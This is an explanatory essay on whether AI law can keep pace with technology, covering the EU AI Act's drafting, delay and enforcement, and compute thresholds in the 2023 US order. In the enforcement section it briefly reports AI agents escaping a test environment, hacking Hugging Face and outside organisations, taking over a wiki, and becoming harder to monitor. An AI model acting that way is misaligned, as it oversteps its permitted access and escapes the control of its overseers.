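# Can regulation keep pace with AI, and should it target uses, training runs or the largest developers?

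## Why law is said to lag behind technology

AI regulation consists of the laws, official orders and standards that governments use to control how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken or the Egg” of AI Regulation*, counts nearly 700 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2024 alone. A common objection to such bills is that technology changes faster than governments can make or revise laws for it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. The usual example is the European Union's AI Act, which legislators rewrote while drafting it and postponed after adopting it.

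The objection that law lags behind technology also bears on the dispute over what an AI law should target. A government can regulate what people do with an AI system, the harm that follows, the model inside the system, or the company that made the model. Some of these change faster than others, so the choice of target affects how soon a law goes out of date.

### The argument and its premises

In steps, the pacing argument runs like this:

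1. Making a law takes years.
2. AI changes substantially within months.
3. A rule describes the technology that existed when its drafters wrote it.
4. Therefore rules on AI are obsolete by the time they apply.

All three premises are empirical. The dates on statutes can settle one of the first two, and measurements of AI systems can settle the other. The third has to be checked law by law, because drafters choose whether to name a technique or a product, and only some do. The conclusion also needs a premise that the list leaves out, that the change in technology affects something the rule depends on. For example, faster chips do not affect a law that forbids employers to reject applicants because of their age.

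There is striking evidence for the second premise. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps on its own. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test that gives agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026 the American developer Anthropic released a model that it reported had scored 41.3% (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months. It does not follow that any particular law went out of date in those months. The change would have outdated a statute that assumed agents could not finish a freelance job, but not a statute on age discrimination.

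### Collingridge and Marchant

The worry that law lags behind technology is older than AI. David Collingridge, a professor at the University of Aston in England, gave the classic account in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that governments could control a technology while it is young, but nobody yet knows enough about its harmful effects to justify trying. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why. Early designs are still easy to change, but their effects show only after people have deployed them at scale and rearranged their affairs around them. By then, some groups have an interest in keeping the technology, and they obstruct control.

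Writers on responsible innovation cite this dilemma far more than they engage with it, as Genus and Stirling (2018) observe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. It is easily confused with the pacing problem, but Collingridge's difficulty is missing knowledge. Even a parliament that could pass a law overnight would not know what to put in it when a technology is new.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that technologies develop at an accelerating pace while the legal machinery is "if anything, slowing down". He pointed to gridlocked legislatures, agencies that take longer to make rules, and slow courts. As a result, he expected some problems to remain under frameworks that no longer fit them and others to have no meaningful oversight.

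The chapter appeared in Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which has "The Pacing Problem" as its subtitle. The third premise draws on an image from Andrew Askland's introduction to the book. Askland writes that privacy rules often address "a snapshot of a technology" that is already moving away from the concepts in the rules. Askland also summarises Marchant's evidence, which includes decades of exponential growth in computing power and a case from American clean-air law. Congress tied the duty to meet ozone limits to one particular standard and made no allowance for a new one, so enforcing the duty unaltered after the standard changed would be absurd. Yet the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. The case supports the premise about drafting much better than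 the premise about speed, because Congress failed to provide for a change it had scheduled itself, not for a sudden invention.

### The parts of lag

"The law is behind" can mean several things, and it helps to divide the delay into four parts:

- **Recognition lag** runs from the appearance of a technology or a practice to the first formal proposal for a law about it.
- **Enactment lag** runs from the proposal to adoption.
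- **Application lag** runs from adoption to the day on which the duties bind anyone.
- **Revision lag** runs from adoption to the first amendment. It can end before the law applies, because a legislature is free to amend or repeal a law that has not yet taken effect.

Researchers can date the last three lags from official records. Recognition lag has no agreed starting point. One could count from the first prototype, the first sale or the first person harmed.

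A long delay at any of these stages may have causes other than the speed of technology. Karanai Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for the American Academy of Actuaries, distinguishes deliberate delays from unintended ones. Regulators may wait to avoid stifling a young industry, or because many inventions fail and rules for them would be wasted effort. Other causes are harder to defend. Agencies dispute which of them has jurisdiction, and they can spend years on a draft before the public sees it. Some companies, such as Uber, grow fast in a legal grey area and then enlist their customers to lobby for them. AI's speed may make all of these problems worse, but several of them would slow a law on any subject.

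Britain offers a recent example of recognition lag. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry into AI in July 2025 and published its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), on 14 September 2026. After fourteen months, the committee called on the government to introduce an AI bill, so the process of enacting a law had not yet begun. Over nearly the same period, the top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. The committee conceded that "No report can keep pace with the accelerating change created by AI".

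Its report is also a good current statement of the pacing view. The committee warned that AI is developing so fast that governments and human rights protections "risk being left behind". Its chair, Alex Sobel MP, went further in the UK Parliament's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), saying that the present approach to AI is not "fit for purpose" anywhere in the world, including Britain.

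Much of the detail, though, is about who should hold which powers rather than about speed. British law on AI is spread over many statutes and regulators, with no single body to coordinate them. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop the release. Computer Weekly, covering the committee's hearings, reported that Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI with medicines, which no developed country would leave without a specific regulator. The regulators preferred a coordinating body to a single new authority, but the committee recommended the single authority. A quicker Parliament might have settled such questions sooner, but they would exist even if AI were not advancing.

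### Whether slow law is worse law

Some lawyers accept that AI outpaces legislatures but conclude that lawmakers should not hurry to catch up. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting. They call statutes "sticky" because companies build their business around them, a compliance industry develops an interest in keeping them, and bad rules survive by inertia. Bad rules can also spread, as when a Californian rule on furniture flammability became in effect a national standard and helped to fill American homes with flame-retardant chemicals whose harm to health people understood only later. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) puts the position most bluntly: "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it". Its reasons are that forecasts of technology are unreliable and that early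 statutes invite biased enforcement and capture by the industries they regulate.

Dickinson and Frazier would rely on the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. If a company's chatbot defames someone, a court can ask the old question of whether the company culpably released a false and damaging statement. If an autonomous machine injures someone, the court can ask whether the design was defective or the operator careless. Judges don't need a definition of AI to do this. Dickinson and Frazier admit that judges are slow, but they think a slow correction is better than a fast mistake that nobody can undo.

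Askland replies in the introduction that technologies become hard to change too. Once other industries and habits have grown up around a design, the law may be unable to change it, even if a better path was plainly available earlier. The disagreement is therefore about whether a bad statute or an entrenched technology is harder to reverse, and the answer probably varies with the harm. A misjudged paperwork duty is a nuisance that a legislature can repeal, but damages paid after a catastrophe are a poor remedy.

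### What a law can target

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, objects to the way in which both sides frame the matter. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, points out that the metaphor of a race turns "law" and "technology" into two things, each with a measurable position on a track, and that nobody has explained why this is appropriate. Most inventions need no legal response. The electric can opener did not. Killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a new device, as Bennett Moses remarks in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*. What creates legal trouble is new conduct that a technology makes possible, and the trouble comes in four forms:

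- People may want a special law to restrict or encourage the new conduct.
- It may be unclear how an existing rule applies to it.
- An existing rule may cover too much or too little.
- An existing rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true.

Only the last of these problems is strictly obsolescence. People who make the pacing argument tend to call all four obsolescence, though a court can often resolve uncertainty without a new statute.

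Lyria Bennett Moses's UNSW profile lists "the problems of treating 'technology' as an object of regulation" among her research subjects. She also doubts that "technology-neutral" drafting, which avoids naming any technique, can keep a statute working as techniques change. She looks instead to agencies, courts and law reform bodies to keep the whole system up to date. Dickinson and Frazier give the example of the US Copyright Act of 1976, which covers works in any medium "now known or later developed" but which courts have still struggled to apply to works that people make with AI.

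A legislator therefore has to choose the law's trigger, the fact that brings someone under its duties. Comparing the possible triggers requires a few AI terms. In training, a developer runs a program that finds patterns in a large body of data and builds a statistical model from them. Deployment is the later step, when someone uses the model on real people and tasks. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which legal duties begin. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses each time it answers or acts.

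Suppose a supermarket chain receives thousands of job applications and buys software to rank them. The seller built the software on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. A woman of 58 applies and hears nothing. Four kinds of rule could apply to her case.

| Kind of rule | Trigger | Possible effect in the supermarket's case |
|---|---|---|
| Use-based | What someone deploys the system to do | The chain must tell applicants that software ranks them, because it is screening people for jobs. |
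| Outcome-based | A harm or a forbidden result, whatever technology caused it | The woman can sue if the chain rejected her because of her age, whether a manager or a model made the choice. |
| Model-based | A property of the model, such as its training compute | The developer must test the model for serious dangers before release, because its training compute exceeded the threshold. Hiring has nothing to do with it. |
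| Entity-based | A property of a company, such as its revenue or its spending on AI research | The developer must explain how it manages risk across all its models, including those it has not released, because of its size. |

Liability law is the main outcome-based rule, but a regulator can also set a measurable result in advance and let the company decide how to achieve it. Karanai Margan uses "outcome-based" in this second sense.

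A year later the chain replaces its ranking software with an agent that interviews applicants by telephone. A use-based rule about "screening job applicants" still covers the new system, but a rule about "software that ranks written applications" no longer does. Use-based rules can therefore also become outdated if their drafters describe the tool instead of the decision. The outcome-based rule still applies because it prohibits age discrimination however applicants are screened. Its weakness is that the woman has to suspect something went wrong before she can sue, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them.

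A model-based rule depends on a training-compute threshold, which can cover too few models or too many. If a developer gets the same abilities from less training, or by using more inference compute, a model may be as dangerous as its predecessors and still fall below the threshold. Dickinson and Frazier object that, as training runs grow, the threshold will cover many more models than legislators intended. An entity-based rule avoids both problems as long as the most capable models come from very large companies. These companies are usually called frontier developers, though each statute has its own definition. The rule would not cover a small firm that built a comparable model with a clever method.

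Uses and outcomes look like steadier targets for regulation. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulation address use cases and impact, and use technical proxies sparingly. But if a rule applies only at deployment, the first duty falls on a user such as a supermarket hiring staff, which did not build the model and probably cannot inspect it. The Joint Committee criticises British law for applying mainly at deployment, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. A use-based rule on hiring also does not cover dangers that arise before deployment, such as the theft of a model from the developer's servers before it goes on sale.

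## The EU AI Act, rewritten while drafted and postponed after adoption

The European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Under the proposal, the rules for an AI system depended mainly on its use. The Commission sorted systems into tiers by how much their uses could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, would be illegal. High-risk systems would have to meet a long list of requirements before companies could sell them. Chatbots and deepfakes would only require telling people what they were dealing with, and most other AI, such as spam filters, would carry no new duties.

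The high-risk tier has two parts, which now have different deadlines. One covers stand-alone systems used for purposes listed in an annex to the Act, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. The other covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. In both parts, the heaviest duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must manage risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and show before the sale that the system meets the requirements. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has lighter duties.

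### What the 2021 text could not cover

These tiers work only for a system with an intended purpose. In the supermarket's case, the company that sold the ranking software would have had the duties of a provider of a high-risk system, because it sold the software for hiring. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model would have had no such duties, because it had not sold the model for any particular use. Yet the software company could hardly check the model for bias, or document how the developer had trained it, without the developer's help.

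Governments had noticed the gap before most of the public had heard of such models. The Council of the European Union, in which national governments vote on EU laws, adopted its version of the text on 6 December 2022, six days after the American developer OpenAI released ChatGPT. That version already covered general-purpose AI but left the details to a later act of the Commission. General-purpose AI had been a minor issue in the debate, and ChatGPT made it the main one. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models". France, Germany and Italy resisted in November, preferring codes of conduct to binding rules. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models. The Parliament and the Council signed the Act on 13 June 2024, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, and it entered into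 force on 1 August.

Enactment therefore took almost 38 months. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took 51 months from proposal to adoption, even though legislators did not have to deal with ChatGPT's release partway through. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that ChatGPT added little to the time a large EU law usually takes. ChatGPT also did not make the whole draft obsolete, since the high-risk tier still covers a firm that screens applicants with a chatbot. The draft's problem was that it covered too little, which is one of the four kinds of legal problem that Bennett Moses distinguishes.

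### The added chapter and its threshold

The new chapter made the Act partly a model-based law. Its basic duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. Providers must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training content (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*).

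Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough that they could cause large-scale harm, have further duties. They must test the models for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control.

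Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines. A provider whose model exceeds this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may then argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. The threshold therefore mainly determines which providers must notify the Commission and who has the burden of proof.

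Legislators left detailed tests to a voluntary code of practice rather than writing them into the law, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. Companies can comply with the law in other ways, but Euronews (2025) reported that those that refused to sign the code could expect closer scrutiny.

Legislators also expected the compute threshold to become outdated. They let the Commission change it by delegated act, which allows the Commission to amend secondary details of a law on its own. The Parliament or the Council can block such an act within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. Article 51, as published on ai-act-law.eu, is worded as an obligation: the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically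 unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

The Commission does not appear to have used this power. In September 2026, the copy of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site on the Act, still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made 43 numbered changes to the Act that July, did not amend the article. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and national governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were about to exceed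 the threshold, which legislators had set in 2023 with that year's technology in mind.

This case fits the pacing argument awkwardly. Legislators foresaw that the training-compute threshold would go out of date and provided a quick way to change it, so the drafting was sound on this point. Whether training compute is a good measure is a separate dispute. Bertuzzi describes the difficulty as a tension between adaptability and legal predictability. A developer planning next year's training run wants to know which rules will apply, and every change to the threshold would free some companies from duties or impose duties on others.

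### The Digital Omnibus

The Act's duties were to start in stages. The bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. The high-risk duties were to follow on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products.

Legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties before anyone had to comply with them. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became Regulation 2026/1744. Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, and the Parliament voted for it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June (Council of the European Union, 2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months, and the duties for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August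 2028, a delay of twelve. Lewis Silkin (2026), a British law firm, calls the Omnibus the first formal set of amendments to the Act. It came just under 25 months after the Act was adopted.

#### Why standards mattered

The official reason was mostly about technical standards. The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms. For example, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Legislators left European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to work out what this means in practice. Committees of experts, many of them from industry, write the standards by consensus. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has accepted, regulators presume that it has met the corresponding requirement. If no standard exists, the provider has to decide for itself what is good enough, and a regulator may later disagree.

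Some manufacturers could have needed a certificate that almost nobody was able to issue. EU product law often lets a company assess its own product. Under Article 43 of the Act, a company whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements. Otherwise it must hire an outside assessor, and governments were also late in setting up the system for approving assessors.

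The Commission had asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. The Act allows the Commission to write common specifications itself when this happens, but in the recitals, the part of a regulation that explains its reasons, the European Union conceded that these and other guidance were late too. It also blamed the slow creation of national authorities. According to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which office would be the contact point for supervising the market. The deadline had been August 2025.

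#### Standards, lobbying or technology

These explanations are credible but incomplete. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, but four months later it proposed a delay of up to sixteen months. The standards were already overdue in July, so their absence cannot by itself explain why the Commission changed its mind. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises reporting by Satariano and Kang of the New York Times that fears about Europe's competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation. Cooley, an American law firm, mentions pressure from member states as well as from industry.

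The Omnibus also loosens the Act in ways that have nothing to do with late standards. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff reach a sufficient level of "AI literacy", and need only take measures to support it. The definition of a safety component is narrower, and most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Companies with up to 750 employees get relief that the Act had reserved for smaller ones. The Commission had also proposed to drop the duty to register systems that a provider itself judges not to be high-risk, but the Parliament and the Council kept it in a simplified form.

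The Commission had wanted the duties to start some months after the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The adopted text makes those the start dates. Companies can plan around them, but the duties will start then whether the standards arrive early or not at all.

Technical change seems to have played little part in the postponement, and the recital that justifies the new dates does not mention it. A fast-moving field may well make standards harder to write, but these standards also cover record-keeping and quality management, which do not change from one model to the next. The best reading of the evidence is that missing standards and authorities created a real obstacle, and that the response to it was a political choice. Governments could have pressed the standards bodies sooner, named their own authorities, or applied the clearer duties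 on time.

#### For and against the delay

Defenders of the delay argue that it would have been unfair and expensive to enforce requirements that nobody could yet put into practice. Cooley describes "genuine legal uncertainty about how companies could demonstrate conformity". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists the standards among the causes of the extension and notes that, as a future remedy, the Commission must now request unified standards covering both the AI Act and existing product law. Banks, which use AI to score borrowers, welcomed the delay, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026).

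In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities voiced concern about postponing the core high-risk duties while AI was developing so quickly. They suggested keeping the original date for some of these duties, such as transparency. Until December 2027, discrimination law and the GDPR protect a rejected job applicant, but the AI Act does not require the company that built the software for ranking applicants to test it for bias first.

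The sixteen-month delay may also let more products escape the high-risk duties permanently, because those duties do not apply to systems already on the market when the deadline arrives, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type of system, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can go on selling identical units afterwards. Systems for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030 in any case. Rapid technical change would limit the exemption's effect, because a company that redesigns its software every year will soon lose it.

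### The ban on intimate images

The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also made the Act stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned marketing or using AI to make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material.

The ban applies to providers whose systems are meant to make such material, like the "nudifier" apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. It also applies if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without much technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it, which can be true of a general-purpose image generator. People and organisations that use AI break the law only if they use it for the purpose of making such material, so an accidental image does not count. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, physically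 impossible depictions, or material to which the person shown has freely and explicitly consented.

The ban's wording is more durable than a compute threshold because it names no technique and sets no number. In the recitals, legislators gave examples of safeguards, such as filtering training data, training a model to refuse, and detecting abuse, and said that adequacy should be judged against the state of the art. As safeguards improve, providers will have to do more, without an amendment to the law.

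Legislators did cite technology here, writing that the "deployment and widespread use" of such systems since the Act's adoption made the ban necessary. But DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude pictures of women from clothed ones, had appeared in June 2019, almost two years before the Commission proposed the Act. The scale had changed since then, and probably the politics. In the weeks around New Year 2026, users of the social network X had xAI's chatbot Grok turn photographs of real women and some children into sexualised pictures in very large numbers. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 had contained no ban. Lewis Silkin reports that the ban was added during the negotiations on the Parliament's initiative. The regulation names no company, but the timing makes Grok the most likely reason for the ban.

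The ban had to go through the full legislative procedure because the Commission cannot use its delegated powers to change the list of banned practices. Even so, it became law quickly. Less than five months passed between signature and application, compared with more than 41 months for the stand-alone high-risk duties.

| Part of the Act | First formal proposal | Signed | Applies from | Proposal to application |
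|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original banned practices | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 February 2025 | 45 months |
| Duties on general-purpose models | December 2022, in the Council's version | June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 32 months |
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 79 months |
| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 August 2028 | 87 months |
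| Ban on intimate images and child abuse material | After November 2025, during negotiations | July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | About 12 months at most |

The figure for the ban counts from the day the Commission proposed the Omnibus, which favors critics who say the law is too slow. Counting from DeepNude instead gives almost seven and a half years, nearly all of it recognition lag. The institutions could move fast once they had decided they wanted a ban.

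The high-risk duties could not necessarily have applied as quickly, because they require documents, tests and in some cases an outside assessor, whereas a ban only requires companies to avoid something. But the ban's "reasonable and adequate" safeguards are about as vague as the high-risk rules' "appropriate" accuracy, and legislators let the ban take effect without waiting for a standard to define those safeguards. They were evidently willing to accept some legal uncertainty when the harm was plain and few companies wanted to defend the product.

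### Enforcement against general-purpose models

The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that for the first year the duties applied, but the Commission could neither investigate nor fine anyone. It therefore depended on developers' goodwill when, in spring 2026, it wanted access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesperson could only promise to obtain access "if needed" once the new powers began in August.

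Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, order a company to reduce risks, and impose fines. The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In extreme cases the Commission can withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier pointedly mentioned this power in September, adding that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order".

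The staff behind these powers is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The AI Office acted soon, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) counts more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

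By then a case had arisen that the Act did not clearly cover. In July OpenAI models had escaped a restricted testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models in research, development or prototyping that are not yet on the market, and the duties to manage systemic risk and report serious incidents begin only when a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that, by OpenAI's account, the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal one it never released.

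The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as damage to health, property or fundamental rights. It is therefore unclear what reporting deadline, if any, applies when a model behaves in a way nobody intended but causes no such damage. OpenAI sent the Commission a report after its agents took over a German wiki, for example, although nobody had stolen anything or shown measurable harm.

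In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

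Critics want the Commission to do more than ask questions. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said that the Commission's working methods do not suit such rapid developments, according to Politico. The Future Society and two other civil society groups wrote an open letter to EU leaders, backed by supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, calling for the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the means to check those claims, including how much compute a company has used.

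Voss's complaint applies the pacing argument to enforcement, and the AI Office's small staff partly supports it. But understaffing does not explain the Hugging Face problem. Legislators tied the duties to when a model goes on the market, and a lab can run a dangerous model for months before then. Even a much larger AI Office would face the same question about its powers over a model the developer keeps to itself.

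## The 2023 US executive order and the training-compute threshold

The United States used a training-compute threshold before the European Union did. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions about AI. One part required developers of very large models, identified by their training compute, to report to the government. The main threshold was 10^26 FLOP, ten times the one that EU negotiators agreed on that December.

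### What companies had to report

The reporting duties are in section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023). They covered "dual-use foundation models", roughly general-purpose models that are, or could easily become, very good at something dangerous, such as designing weapons or breaking into computers. A company that was developing such a model, or intended to, had to tell the Department of Commerce:

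- what training it was carrying out or planning, and how it protected that work from attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that result from training and that anyone needs in order to run the model, and how the company protected them
- how the model had done in red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous flaws

The order left it to Commerce to define these models in technical terms and set interim thresholds. A model counted if its developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train it, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone who had or was building a cluster of fast-connected machines in a single data centre also had to report its location and computing power if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. None of these rules required a company to reach a particular level of safety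 or let Commerce block a release.

The duties began quickly because they needed no new statute. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. In September it proposed following the survey with quarterly reports, in a draft rule published in the Federal Register (2024). Officials expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, and noted that 10^26 was more than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use. The draft kept that figure but changed the hardware trigger, less than a year after the order. It raised the required connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre.

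President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The reasons stated in that document concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and AI appears there only in the title of Biden's order.

Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. An executive order has no public proposal stage, so it has no enactment lag to compare with the AI Act's 38 months. The application lag for Biden's order was under three months, compared with almost fourteen for the EU's duties on general-purpose models. The order was revoked for political reasons. It was easy both to issue and to revoke because a president can do either alone.

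### How to estimate training compute

The threshold outlasted the order in other laws and bills, so it matters what it measures. A model's training compute can be estimated from just the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text.

For each token, the model first predicts what comes next. In this step each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training program then works out how to adjust every parameter to improve the prediction, and this takes about twice as much work, or four operations. The total is about six operations per parameter per token:

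training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published both numbers. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the figure in Meta's paper. The model's training compute is almost four times the EU threshold and 38% of the American one.

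The formula's result for a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, depends on which parameters are counted. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, counts only the active ones, which gives a figure closer to the arithmetic the chips performed. The model Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and its developer trained it on 17 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the EU threshold. Counting all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25, about four times the threshold.

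### From operations to chips and dollars

Llama 3.1 405B also gives a sense of how much hardware 10^26 operations require. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips. In the main configuration, each chip did about 400 trillion useful operations per second, roughly 40% of NVIDIA's theoretical peak of 989 trillion for the number format Meta used. Chips fall short of the peak because they lose time waiting for data and for one another.

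At that speed, one chip does 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. The table uses a price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which Heim and Koessler (2024) assume in *Training Compute Thresholds* and describe as rather optimistic.

| Training run | Operations | H100 chip-hours | Days on 16,384 chips | Cost at $1.80 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 6.9 million | 18 | $12.5 million |
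| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 26 million | 67 | $47 million |
| Threshold in the US order | 10^26 | 69 million | 177 | $125 million |

These estimates cover one clean training run and exclude staff, failed experiments and repairs. Meta actually used about 31 million chip-hours for this model. The dollar figures are also sensitive to the assumptions. At $3 per chip-hour, a training run at the American threshold would cost about $208 million. Heim and Koessler estimate $70 million, which implies that each chip does about 710 trillion useful operations per second. That is well above what Meta achieved, though chips can work faster with a less precise number format.

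The order's hardware threshold matches its model threshold well. A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at the peak speed given above. Running at 40% of its peak, it could train a model at the 10^26-operation threshold in about a month. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, about a sixth of that capacity, and neither the cluster nor the model would have reached its threshold.

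The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months. Setting the threshold at 10^26 rather than 10^25 therefore delays when a given class of models comes under the law by about 20 months, which is longer than the order was in force.

### The case for compute as a first filter

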